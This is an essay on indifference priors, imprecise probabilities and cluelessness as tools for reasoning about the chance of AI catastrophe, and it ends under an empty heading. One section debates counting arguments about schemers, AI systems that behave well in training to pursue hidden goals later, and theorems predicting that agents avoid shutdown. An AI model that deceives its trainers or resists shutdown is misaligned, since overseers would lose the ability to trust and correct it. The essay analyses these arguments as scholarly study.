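# Imprecise Probabilities and Cluelessness as Alternatives to Indifference Priors in AI Risk Reasoning

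## Equal probabilities under ignorance, and where Greaves says they stop working

An indifference prior starts by assigning equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Statisticians use such priors to begin an analysis before they have any data, and other people use them when they have to estimate the probability of something nobody has observed. A catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence is one example, because no past record gives its frequency. Some philosophers and statisticians think that ignorance this deep calls for an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of values instead of one number. A related debate, mostly in ethics, concerns cluelessness, the position of someone who cannot tell which of two acts would turn out better because most of the consequences of either act are unpredictable.

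Both debates use credences, which are degrees of belief in a proposition, from 0 for certain falsehood to 1 for certain truth. Credences guide action through expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by one's credence that the act would lead to it. An act with an even chance of saving ten lives or none has an expected value of five lives, so on this measure it beats an act that saves four for sure. Expected value cannot be calculated without credences, so it matters a good deal where they come from when there is little evidence.

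### One rule, several answers

The oldest answer is to share credence equally among the possible cases. De Moivre and Laplace championed it, and John Maynard Keynes later gave it the name "principle of indifference", although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes, Keynes was no friend of the principle. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives it an exact form; her paper, Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, is also the main source for the limits discussed below. Let Q1, …, Qn be propositions of which at most one can be true, and suppose that a person's evidence favours none of them over any other. Let Q be the proposition that one of them is true. Then for every credence function C that this person may rationally hold, and for all i and j,

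C(Qi|Q) = C(Qj|Q).

The bar means "given". If the person is sure that Q is true, each of the n possibilities gets credence 1/n. For example, someone who knows only that a coin is about to land, and not whether it is fair, should have credence 1/2 in heads, because any other number looks arbitrary.

The principle of indifference can give conflicting answers when there is more than one way to partition the same possibilities, that is, to divide them into mutually exclusive cases that cover everything that might happen. Greaves uses the example of a book about to be taken from a shelf where every cover has a single colour. The principle gives a probability of 1/2 that the book is red if the cases are red and not-red, but 1/n if the cases are n colours including red. One could dismiss this example because neither division is especially natural (it is unclear, for instance, whether turquoise is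 a separate colour), so the principle may not apply.

The cube factory example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Bas van Fraassen, is harder to dismiss. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we know nothing else about how it works. The credence we should have that the next cube has a side below half a foot depends on which quantity we spread our credence over evenly.

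| Quantity treated as uniform | Range | The same event, redescribed | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0 to 1 foot | below 1/2 foot | 1/2 |
| Face area | 0 to 1 square foot | below 1/4 square foot | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 1 cubic foot | below 1/8 cubic foot | 1/8 |

Length, area and volume are all natural ways to measure a cube, and the event is the same in every row. More generally, if one treats the k-th power of the side as uniform, for any positive k, the credence is (1/2)^k, so a suitable k gives any value strictly between 0 and 1. Under ignorance, the principle therefore fixes no number until someone picks a scale.

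One attempted repair comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who proposed that a person should assign the same probabilities to any two problems about which they have the same knowledge. This sometimes leaves only one candidate assignment. Many problems don't raise the difficulty at all. If a prize is behind one of three doors, it would be odd to worry about reparametrising the doors. But assigning equal probabilities may not work for a question whose cases nobody has laid out in advance.

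### Counting the goals of an AI

Questions about the goals of future AI systems are of that second sort. A common argument is that training could give a very capable system any of a vast range of goals, and only a tiny fraction of these are compatible with human survival. So, without good reason to think that training favours that fraction, the system will probably have harmful goals. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith has given a version about schemers, systems that behave well in training to pursue ulterior goals later. Carlsmith argues that a system that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could earn it with almost any long-range goal. In that sense there are "more" schemers, so other things equal one should expect training to produce one.

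Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that this argument relies on the principle of indifference and shares its usual defect. They parodied it with a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked examples. Roughly 10^430,096,561 functions fit those examples perfectly, and almost all of them get most other sums wrong. The counting argument therefore implies that the network should fail on new sums. Networks trained on this problem generalise, however, because training does not sample evenly from all the functions that fit the data. Networks that generalise badly are still available. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that scored almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new data, and these sat close to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

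This seems decisive as an objection to the step from "more numerous" to "more likely", but it is much weaker as grounds for optimism. The evidence that networks generalise comes from their performance on test data, and a competent schemer would perform well there too.

The result also depends on how one divides the outcomes. If the only two cases are catastrophe and no catastrophe, indifference gives catastrophe a probability of 1/2. If the outcomes are divided finely by goals, the probability is near 1. A defender of counting could argue that goals are the right things to count. Belrose and Pope consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply indifference only to variables that explain the others, which favours counting goals if a system's goals explain its behaviour. They answer that attributing goals to a system is only a way of classifying patterns in its behaviour, so the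 behaviour is more fundamental. This is a dispute about what goals are, which probability theory will not settle.

More recent criticism targets the formal results. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about agents that move between a finite number of states, each with a reward. Among the ways of reassigning those rewards to states, at least as many favour moving to a region with more options as favour moving to one with fewer. Shutdown is modelled as a single state with no exit, so it offers the fewest options and "most" reward functions favour avoiding it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asks what happens if designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions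 favour entering it. If this correctly predicts how agents would behave, designers have an easy way to remove the danger. If a sophisticated agent would instead regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states doesn't indicate what it would do. Either way, the argument from shutdown avoidance has the same problem as the cube factory, because dividing one outcome into many changes what counts as "most".

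Thorstad also argues that it matters where values come from. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If blackmail and murder are added to the available acts, the great majority of ways to shuffle the values among the acts favour some crime. But the chance that this person turns criminal has hardly changed, because their values came from learning, which does not assign values at random.

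In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges argues that counting is still the core of the case made by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As part of the evidence, Gyges quotes a claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it was trained. This reading is contestable, since a claim about every training method might rest on beliefs about training rather than on the size of a space. The best defence of counting is a comment on *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong that presses the partition objection. The commenter argues that friendly goals would fill only a tiny part of almost any space, unless the space was chosen to favour them. The original poster replies that this merely counts spaces instead of goals, and adds by way of comparison that hardly any of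 the DNA sequences that would build an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not that hard to set up a selection process that favours legs.

The author and the commenter end up closer than they began. The author grants that counting possible goals gives some evidence, and the commenter grants that nearly all the work is in finding out how the details of training change the odds. How much evidence counting gives before anyone looks at the training is still an open question. How training affects goals is an empirical question, and assigning equal probabilities to the possible goals doesn't help answer it.

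### Lenman's objection and a restricted principle

Greaves reports a widespread consensus that the principle of indifference is false, but she defends a limited version of it. Her defence responds to James Lenman, who argued in 2000 that the unpredictability of the future counts against consequentialism, the view that the moral status of an act depends entirely on the goodness of its consequences.

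Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, retells Lenman's main example. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard destroys a village but on a whim spares a pregnant woman, Angie. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so the consequences of Richard's mercy include the deaths of the millions of people Hitler killed. Greaves points out that everyday acts can have equally far-reaching effects. When someone stops to help an old lady across the road, both of them arrive everywhere a little later for the rest of the day, which shifts other people's journeys by a few seconds. Eventually, a couple conceives a different child as a result, and everything that child ever does is among the consequences of the help.

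The number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation, so its remote effects don't fade as G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested. Nor can we expect the good and bad effects to cancel, as others have hoped. In a random walk of n independent steps, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, the expected size of the total grows with the square root of n, so after 10,000 steps the net effect is typically many times larger than any single step. Greaves therefore concedes a good part of Lenman's case, agreeing that nobody can have credence much above 1/2 that either of two acts will in fact turn out better.

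Shiller argues that even that much persistence disappears if the world contains enough genuinely chancy events. If someone puts the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffles fairly, the chance of drawing any given card is the same as if they hadn't moved it. Generations of chance events might shuffle history in the same way, so that sparing Angie changed the probability of Hitler's birth without much changing the probability of someone like him. Whether the world is chancy in the required sense is an open question in physics and metaphysics.

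Greaves does not need the world to be chancy. Her reply is that decisions should follow expected value, and there the remote effects drop out. Let E1 and E2 be two possible remote effects, say a murderous dictator in the 22nd century and no such dictator. Perhaps helping the old lady would lead to E1 and walking on to E2. Perhaps it is the other way round. For every story of the first kind there is a counterpart of the second kind that is precisely as plausible. Give each of the two hypotheses credence p, and write V for value. Together they contribute

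p[V(E1) − V(E2)] + p[V(E2) − V(E1)] = 0

to the difference in expected value between the acts. The old lady's safe crossing is all that remains, and it favours helping.

Lenman objects that equal credence in the two stories rests on the principle of indifference, which leads to contradictions. Greaves agrees that it rests on some such principle and that the unrestricted principle is false. But almost any true principle is a special case of some false generalisation, so the paradoxes leave room for true restricted versions. People rely on these restricted versions all the time. Medical statisticians start from flat priors when they interpret trial results, and a patient who rejected all indifference reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about which treatment is likely to help. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, had similarly argued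 that the principle has no independent justification but that practical rationality cannot do without it.

Greaves admits that she cannot state the restriction, and relies on the intuition that the old lady is one of the cases where equal probabilities are justified. Symmetry gives that intuition some support. In the cube factory, the probabilities change with the scale used. In the old lady case, the two hypotheses are symmetrical, so if someone divides the dictator story into finer variants, each variant still has an opposite counterpart and the sum is still zero. Greaves calls ignorance of remote effects under this sort of symmetry simple cluelessness, and does not consider it a problem for anybody.

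### Complex cluelessness

Her second kind of case has no mirror. Complex cluelessness about two acts, A1 and A2, arises when three conditions hold:

- **CC1:** there are some reasons to think that A1's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than A2's;
- **CC2:** there are also some reasons to think the reverse, that A2's would systematically tend to be substantially better than A1's;
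- **CC3:** it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

Greaves takes her main example from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with a given amount of money or time. Charity evaluators have long ranked the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets, near the top for good done per dollar. The standard calculation she describes counts the deaths the nets prevent among children under five. In lecture slides on the same argument, she puts the cost at about $3,000 per life saved, or $50 per year of healthy life.

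Saving a child also affects other people, and the calculation leaves those effects out. The population is larger by one for perhaps 60 years, and the child may grow up and have children. Lower child mortality changes how many children other parents choose to have, by an amount that is hard to estimate. If the net result is a bigger population, it is unclear whether that is good, because there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. The effects at stake could easily exceed the benefit to the child. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's worry that health services paid for from abroad may make a government less inclined to provide its own, and its citizens less inclined to demand them.

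Greaves concludes that no remotely plausible principle requires equal credence in p and not-p whenever the arguments about p are inconclusive. The evidence can look symmetric when it is described only as reasons for and against, with no agreed way to weigh them, but the symmetry disappears once the reasons are specified. The thought that moving one's hand might set off a hurricane is exactly matched by the thought that keeping it still might. The cases for overpopulation and underpopulation do not match in this way, because they draw on different facts and different values, and either could be the stronger.

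A rule that inconclusive arguments require credence 1/2 can produce inconsistent credences, which supports Greaves. If the arguments are inconclusive about whether the world is overpopulated, underpopulated, or at roughly the right population, the rule gives each of these exclusive possibilities 1/2, for a total of 3/2. Even where an even split is consistent, it would not make the remote effects cancel. They cancel in the old lady's case because they match in size as well as in plausibility. With bednets, a 1/2 credence in a gain of 100 and a 1/2 credence in a loss of 300, for example, would give an expected value of −100, so the verdict still depends on magnitudes that nobody knows.

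A single credence may still be rational in such cases. Greaves takes seriously a sceptic who says that each person should settle on some precise credence, by whatever means, and then maximise expected value as usual, and she allows that this response may be correct. She explores representing belief by a set of probability functions instead because the sceptic seems to leave out the discomfort people feel at having to decide in this position. Her argument against the even split does not depend on which of these two approaches is right.

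### Does the distinction hold?

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that supposedly simple cases turn out to be complex on inspection. In the earlier example, the old lady may tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her. Hearing such stories may make them more charitable as adults, and so more likely to take up effective altruism, which raises again all the questions about bednets and population. The opposite story, in which the help makes the grandchildren less charitable, is less plausible. Since most acts that matter morally affect other people, Yim expects most of them to eventually have systematic effects, at least one of which will be complex.

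Yim's objection to the example is good, because the mirror symmetry in the butterfly effects of helping someone doesn't extend to its influence on what people think of kindness. It is less clear how much this matters, since every link in the chain through the grandchildren is speculative, and a reason can exist but be weak. If Yim is right, though, cluelessness extends to more cases, leaving fewer where indifference applies, and the objection doesn't restore equal probabilities for bednets.

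Greaves herself raises a doubt from the opposite direction, which is that her three conditions also describe many ordinary choices, such as whether a government should go to war or raise taxes to pay for schools, which job to take, whether to have children, and whether to give up caffeine. In each there are decent reasons on both sides and no canonical way to weigh them. Yet most people use their judgment, accept some arbitrariness and decide, and someone paralysed by every such choice would seem unwell. Greaves leaves open whether the unease of would-be donors is also an overreaction or CC1 to CC3 leave out whatever makes their situation feel different. However, this doubt concerns her account of the unease and has little bearing on credences, since people's calm in choosing a career is no evidence that they should have credence 1/2 that it will turn out best.

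### From acts to a proposition about AI

All of these cases compare two acts, whereas "AI will cause a catastrophe" is a proposition, so it is not obvious that Greaves's conclusions apply to it. One of them carries over fairly directly. Her point about inconclusive arguments concerns any p and not-p, and the arguments about AI catastrophe are of the kind it covers. Theorems about reward functions support one side, observations of how trained networks generalise support the other, and there is no common scale for weighing them. If this description is accurate, the inconclusiveness of the arguments does not by itself require a credence of 1/2 in catastrophe, just as a count of possible goals does not require a credence near 1.

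The conclusion about action is harder to extend to AI catastrophe. CC1 and CC2 concern the tendencies of particular acts, and uncertainty about a proposition doesn't guarantee that they are met. Someone with no idea how likely an AI catastrophe is may still be confident that a cheap precaution would make one less likely and do no harm elsewhere, and so not be clueless about the precaution. Someone else might hold a firm credence of 0.1 in catastrophe but be clueless about whether a proposed law would make it more or less likely. An argument from uncertainty about AI catastrophe to cluelessness about what to do has to show that, for the particular acts available, there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

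## Sets of probabilities as a model of ignorance

The idea that one number cannot express some kinds of uncertainty is usually traced to the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) considered how people arrive at probabilities. We can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the equal faces of the die, and an insurer can estimate the chance of a fire by counting past fires in similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method, because the decision is too unlike any other for a tally of past cases to help. Knight called the first two cases "risk" and the third "uncertainty". Knightian uncertainty now means uncertainty for which the evidence does not warrant a definite probability.

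Knight held that the manufacturer still has probabilities. The manufacturer estimates how the venture will turn out, and then estimates how far to trust that estimate. The result has the form of a probability and lacks only the backing of a group of similar cases. Knight even held that in a single, isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. For example, someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as if the chances were equal. Knight still rejected indifference as an account of what probability is, because with a coin we know that there is no reason to expect heads, which is more than merely lacking one. So Knight distinguishes measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty, but his only way to represent the unmeasurable kind is a number held with less confidence.

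The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out a common argument that a single number is not enough to represent a person's uncertainty. Suppose that one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and that a second coin, which may be biased, has never been tossed. A person who must give one probability of heads for each coin will probably say 1/2 for both, although there is far more evidence for the first answer. Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference in evidence affects how much each credence changes after another toss. If we start with a uniform prior over the possible biases, one head moves the credence for the untested coin from 1/2 to 2/3. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head moves the credence for the tested coin only to about 0.505. This is a good reply, but it doesn't justify preferring to bet once on the tested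 coin rather than the untested one, since both bets have the same expected value. Whether that preference is rational is disputed.

### Levi's credal sets

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) and his book *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) that a state of belief can contain many probability functions. The set of these functions is called a credal set, or, in Bas van Fraassen's term, a representor. Each function obeys the ordinary rules of probability. The values these functions give a proposition make up the person's imprecise credence in it, and the ends of that range are its lower and upper probabilities.

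Daniel Ellsberg introduced the example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Every probability function in the set assigns 1/3 to red. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set, and so does the probability of yellow. But each function that assigns b to black assigns 2/3 − b to yellow, so "black or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3. We could not derive this from the two ranges alone, which is one reason to treat the set as basic and the ranges as summaries of it.

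Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, claims that a person may have no single credence to measure, and complains that people often misread such a set as a list of guesses about one hidden credence. Orthodox Bayesians agree that nobody can measure their own credences to many decimal places, just as nobody can measure a length that way. Levi's claim goes further, because even a superhuman reasoner with perfect self-knowledge could regard several probability functions as permissible, having judged that the evidence made any one number arbitrary. Levi called this state "indeterminate" and used "imprecise" for poor measurement, whereas most later writers use "imprecise" for both.

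Ellsberg's urn shows that the two readings have different consequences. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they maximise expected value with a single hidden credence function, the first preference requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the reverse. Levi argues that if several functions are permissible, nobody has to use the same one in both choices.

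Levi understood the set as suspended judgment between rival probability functions. He thought a person torn between two of them should not rule out a compromise in advance, so he required the set to contain every weighted average of its members. One objection is that averaging can introduce a correlation that none of the original functions contains. Suppose one adviser gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each of them 2/3, and both regard the events as independent. The average of their functions assigns 1/2 to each event but 5/18 to both occurring, instead of the 1/4 that independence requires. Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, acknowledged the objection but kept the requirement.

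### Prices for buying and selling

Levi's account doesn't explain how to find out what is in a person's set. The statistician Peter Walley answered this in terms of bets in his 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. In his theory, a gamble is anything whose payoff depends on how things turn out. Bruno de Finetti had assumed that each person has one fair price for a gamble, so anyone unwilling to buy at some price must be willing to sell at it. C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley built a general theory without it.

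The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* defines a person's lower prevision for a gamble as the highest price they would pay for it, and their upper prevision as the lowest price at which they would sell it. The theory assumes that each extra pound is worth the same to them. For a ticket that pays £1 if X is true, these prices are the lower and upper probability of X. Someone might buy the ticket at up to 20p, sell it at 60p or more, and do neither in between. Selling it for 60p amounts to buying a ticket on not-X for 40p, so the upper probability of X is always one minus the lower probability of not-X.

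Walley's theory puts two constraints on such prices. The weaker is avoiding sure loss, which means that no combination of bets the person would accept is certain to lose money. Someone who would pay 60p for a ticket on X and 50p for a ticket on not-X breaks it, because together they cost £1.10 and always pay £1. Coherence requires in addition that the prices take account of each other's consequences. Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and a person would pay 30p for a ticket on A, 40p for one on B, but at most 50p for one on "A or B". Nobody can exploit this person, but the prices are incoherent, since buying the two separate tickets already amounts to paying 70p for the combined one. Formally, a lower prevision E is coherent if, for all gambles f and g and every positive number λ,

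- E(f) is at least the smallest amount that f can pay;
- E(f + g) ≥ E(f) + E(g);
- E(λf) = λE(f).

De Finetti's single prices satisfy the second condition with an equals sign.

The envelope theorem connects these prices to Levi's sets. It states that a lower prevision is coherent if and only if there is a set of ordinary probability functions whose lowest expected value for each gamble equals the lower prevision of that gamble. We can therefore justify credal sets by betting, as de Finetti did for single probabilities, but with a weaker assumption. The prices don't fix the set completely. A set whose only two functions give X the values 0.2 and 0.6 leads to the same prices as the set that also contains all their averages, so we can't use buying and selling prices to decide whether Levi was right to include the averages.

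### Ten runs without an accident

Walley (1996) applied the theory to a bag of coloured marbles about which we know nothing, not even which colours are possible. The aim was to predict the colour of the next marble in a way that doesn't depend on how we list the possible colours. This is the partition problem in a setting where data can accumulate.

An ordinary Bayesian would start with a prior from a standard family, the Dirichlet distributions, which work like imaginary observations added to the real ones. If the prior is worth s imaginary observations, a fraction t of which are occurrences of some event, then after k occurrences in n real trials the probability that the next trial produces the event is

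(k + st)/(n + s).

A uniform prior adds one imaginary observation to each category. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model fixes only the total number of imaginary observations, s, and lets the share t assigned to a given category take every value between 0 and 1. If that category has appeared k times in n observations, the probability that the next observation falls in it ranges from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

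Suppose a new type of machine has run ten times without an accident, and take s = 2. The probability of an accident on the next run is then as follows.

| How we divide the outcomes | Uniform prior, no runs yet | Uniform prior, ten runs | Walley's range, no runs yet | Walley's range, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident; no accident | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/6 |
| Accident; minor fault; smooth run | 1/3 | 1/13 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/6 |
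| Fire; other accident; no accident | 2/3 | 2/13 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/6 |

The uniform prior changes because each new category adds an imaginary observation. Bernard (2006) points out in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that someone who divides the outcomes finely enough can push the resulting probability as close to 0 or 1 as they like, even after seeing the data. Walley's model uses two imaginary observations however we divide the outcomes, and the share of them that counts as accidents can be anything from none to all.

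*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) describes two principles that Walley thought any model of ignorance should satisfy. Symmetry is the principle of indifference. Embedding requires that the probability of an event not depend on the list of possibilities in which it appears. Walley proved the more general result that only one coherent model satisfies both, and it gives every event that is neither certain nor impossible a probability range from 0 to 1. Anyone who accepts both principles must therefore give up single probabilities under ignorance. One can, however, reject embedding. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that the language we choose to describe a problem already encodes some of our evidence, so the answer can reasonably depend on that language. His argument is plausible for dice, but less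 so for a bag of unknown contents.

The choice of s remains arbitrary. The width of the range is s/(n + s), so it takes s trials to halve the initial width. As s approaches 0, the range shrinks to the observed frequency k/n, and one red marble would make us certain that the next is red. If s is very large, the range hardly narrows. Bernard gives 1 and 2 as the suggested values, partly because with s = 1 the range already agrees with limits that non-Bayesian statisticians derive by other means. This agreement is some reason to choose those values, but it isn't based on information about the machine.

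The choice of s also matters for rare disasters. With no accidents in n runs, the upper probability of an accident is s/(n + s). After ten runs, this is 1/11 for s = 1 and 1/6 for s = 2. After a thousand, it is about 0.001 or 0.002, so doubling s still almost doubles the upper probability. The model also assumes that all the runs are trials of the same kind with the same underlying chances. For Knight's manufacturer, who has no such trials, n is 0 and the range is 0 to 1.

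### Evidence that changes nothing

The usual rule for learning with a credal set is to update each function separately. When someone learns E, they replace each function p that gave E a positive probability with the conditional function p(·|E). Suppose a person's credence in a hypothesis H runs from 0.2 to 0.6, and E is twice as likely if H is true as if it is false. Learning E doubles the odds of H on every function, so the lower probability rises from 0.2 to 1/3 and the upper from 0.6 to 3/4.

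The rule fails badly when the initial range is 0 to 1. Let x be the prior value that a function gives to H, and suppose that E has probability a if H is true and b if it is false, with both positive. The updated value is

ax/(b + (a − b)x),

which rises continuously from 0 to 1 as x does. Every possible answer after the evidence therefore comes from some prior in the set. If E is 100 times as likely under H, a function that started at one in 10,000 ends up near one in 100, but another started at one in a million and ends up near one in 10,000. The range is still 0 to 1, and more evidence of the same kind will not narrow it. Removing the functions that give H exactly 0 or 1 makes no difference to this. Philosophers call the problem belief inertia.

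Walley was untroubled by it and regarded a completely open prior as a trivial model that nobody should expect much from. Susanna Rinard argues that such a prior is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to discard probability functions that gave a very low probability to what actually happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this proposal needs more work. It would presumably need a cut-off, which looks like another arbitrary number.

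Walley's marble model avoids this problem, even though it also starts with a range of 0 to 1 for the next marble, because it does not leave every probability completely open. Suppose there are two colours and s = 2. Before any draw, the model gives a probability of at most 1/3 to the first two marbles differing in colour, whereas a completely open prior over the contents of the bag would allow up to 1/2. The model assumes from the start that marbles from the same bag tend to resemble each other, which allows it to learn. Statisticians call this starting state near-ignorance.

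Piatti and colleagues show how fragile this solution is. They consider cases where we see only an imperfect sign of the thing we care about, as when a medical test stands in for a patient's health. They prove a condition under which near-ignorance again prevents all learning, and argue that even very common statistical problems satisfy it. The cause is extreme priors, which near-ignorance cannot exclude. If we could observe colours perfectly, drawing a single red marble would prove that the bag contains red. Suppose instead that we misperceive a marble of another colour as red once in a thousand draws, and we then see ten reds in a row. If the bag contains no red, the chance of this is 10^−30. But the set includes priors on which the probability that the bag contains any red is far below 10^−30, and on those priors ten mistakes are still the better explanation.

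The same applies to the machine, where the range of 0 to 1/6 depends on the record being infallible. If there is any fixed chance, however small, that an accident is logged as a normal run, then under some prior in the set all ten clean runs can be put down to logging errors, and the upper probability stays at 1. A Bayesian with a single moderate prior can ignore a tiny error rate because it barely affects the answer. Piatti and colleagues conclude that it may be better to look for models of weak belief that are stronger than near-ignorance, even if that means giving up symmetry or embedding. This seems right to the extent that nearly all real records contain errors, but it removes much of the appeal of Walley's answer to the partition problem.

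### A fair coin that stops looking fair

Updating can also make a precise credence imprecise, which philosophers call dilation. The best-known example is from Roger White (2010). Suppose you know nothing about a proposition X, so your credence in it runs from 0 to 1. White, who knows whether X is true, paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He writes "X" on one side and "not-X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He then tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up.

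Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 1/2. Now consider a function that gives X the value x. The coin shows "X" if it landed heads and X is true, or if it landed tails and X is false, so

p(heads | "X" showing) = (1/2)x / [(1/2)x + (1/2)(1 − x)] = x.

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, so can your new credence in heads. If the coin had shown "not-X", that credence would have been 1 − x, which also ranges from 0 to 1.

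White thinks this is absurd. You know nothing about X, so seeing it on the coin seems to give you no evidence about how the coin landed. You also knew before the toss that your credence in heads would end up ranging from 0 to 1 either way. Reflection, a widely held principle, requires your present credence to match the credence you expect to have later, so your credence in heads should already have ranged from 0 to 1, even though you knew the coin was fair.

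The philosopher James M. Joyce replied in 2011 that what the coin shows is irrelevant to heads only if X has a probability of exactly 1/2. Seeing "X" is evidence of heads for someone who thinks X is probable, and evidence of tails for someone who thinks it is improbable. Someone with no settled view about X has no settled view about which way the evidence points, and the wider range correctly represents this. The argument from Reflection assumes that the range is the whole of the belief. A function that assigns X a probability of 0.9 assigns heads 0.9 if "X" shows and 0.1 if "not-X" shows. It assigns equal probability to the two results, so its expected future value for heads is 1/2, as it is for every function in the set. The two results lead to the same range of values for heads, but to different sets of functions.

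Joyce's reply convincingly defends the consistency of dilation. Once "X" is showing, heads and X are either both true or both false, so your credences in them must agree. You can keep 1/2 for heads only by adopting 1/2 for X, which is the indifference the imprecise view set out to avoid. But dilation still causes a practical problem. In terms of Walley's prices, you would pay up to 50p for a £1 ticket on heads before the toss but nothing after seeing the coin, and you know this in advance. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for precise credences, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Dilation undermines this result, although Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that part of it survives.

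The wider your range of credences in X, the more your credence in heads dilates. If your credence in X ran only from 0.4 to 0.6, seeing the coin would widen your credence in heads to just that range. Narrower starting ranges also avoid belief inertia, because evidence can then move both ends. But a person who adopts such a range needs a reason to put the ends at 0.4 and 0.6, and someone ignorant of X has no such reason.

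## Stating the chance of AI catastrophe as a range

A person's p(doom) is their credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Published estimates of p(doom) are an obvious source for the ends of a range, but they cover most of the scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures from 10% to 99.99%, the highest from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance at 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone who estimates such things is "really just making a wild guess".

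The estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. Some mean literal extinction, others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, and many give no date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects recent statements by three AI researchers, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the wording behind the figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) summarises a 2022 tournament between AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the newest expert panel, from May and June 2026.

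| Who and when | Outcome | Time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | ten years | over 10% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI, reported September 2026 | extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | three years | 70% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, cited October 2026 | extinction | none stated | about 50% |
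| Dario Amodei, cited 2025 | something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | none stated | 10–25% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | extinction | 2100 | median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | extinction | 2100 | median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | median 2% |
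| The same panel, if progress is rapid | the same | 2100 | median 10% |

People also get the time limits wrong when they repeat these numbers. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but soon afterwards gives the deadline as 2030.

The definition of a catastrophe can affect the estimate more than the choice of who is estimating. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by then, the median was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines "catastrophic harm" as events that kill more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and its 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of such harm within five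 years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. Small changes of wording seem to matter less. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey, three of four versions of the question gave a median of 5%, and the other gave 10%.

The estimate also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of audience members taken before a public event on AI risk at Harvard. They answered nearly the same question as the 2023 researchers, and their mean was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, so they were not a random sample.

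The last two rows of the table suggest a better way to get a range than collecting other people's numbers. Suppose someone accepts a 2% chance of catastrophe if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, ignores anything in between, and has an imprecise credence of 0.2 to 0.8 that progress will be rapid. Their credence in catastrophe then runs from 3.6% to 8.4%. They still have to defend 0.2 and 0.8, but these concern the pace of AI progress, about which there is much more evidence.

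### What a range can mean

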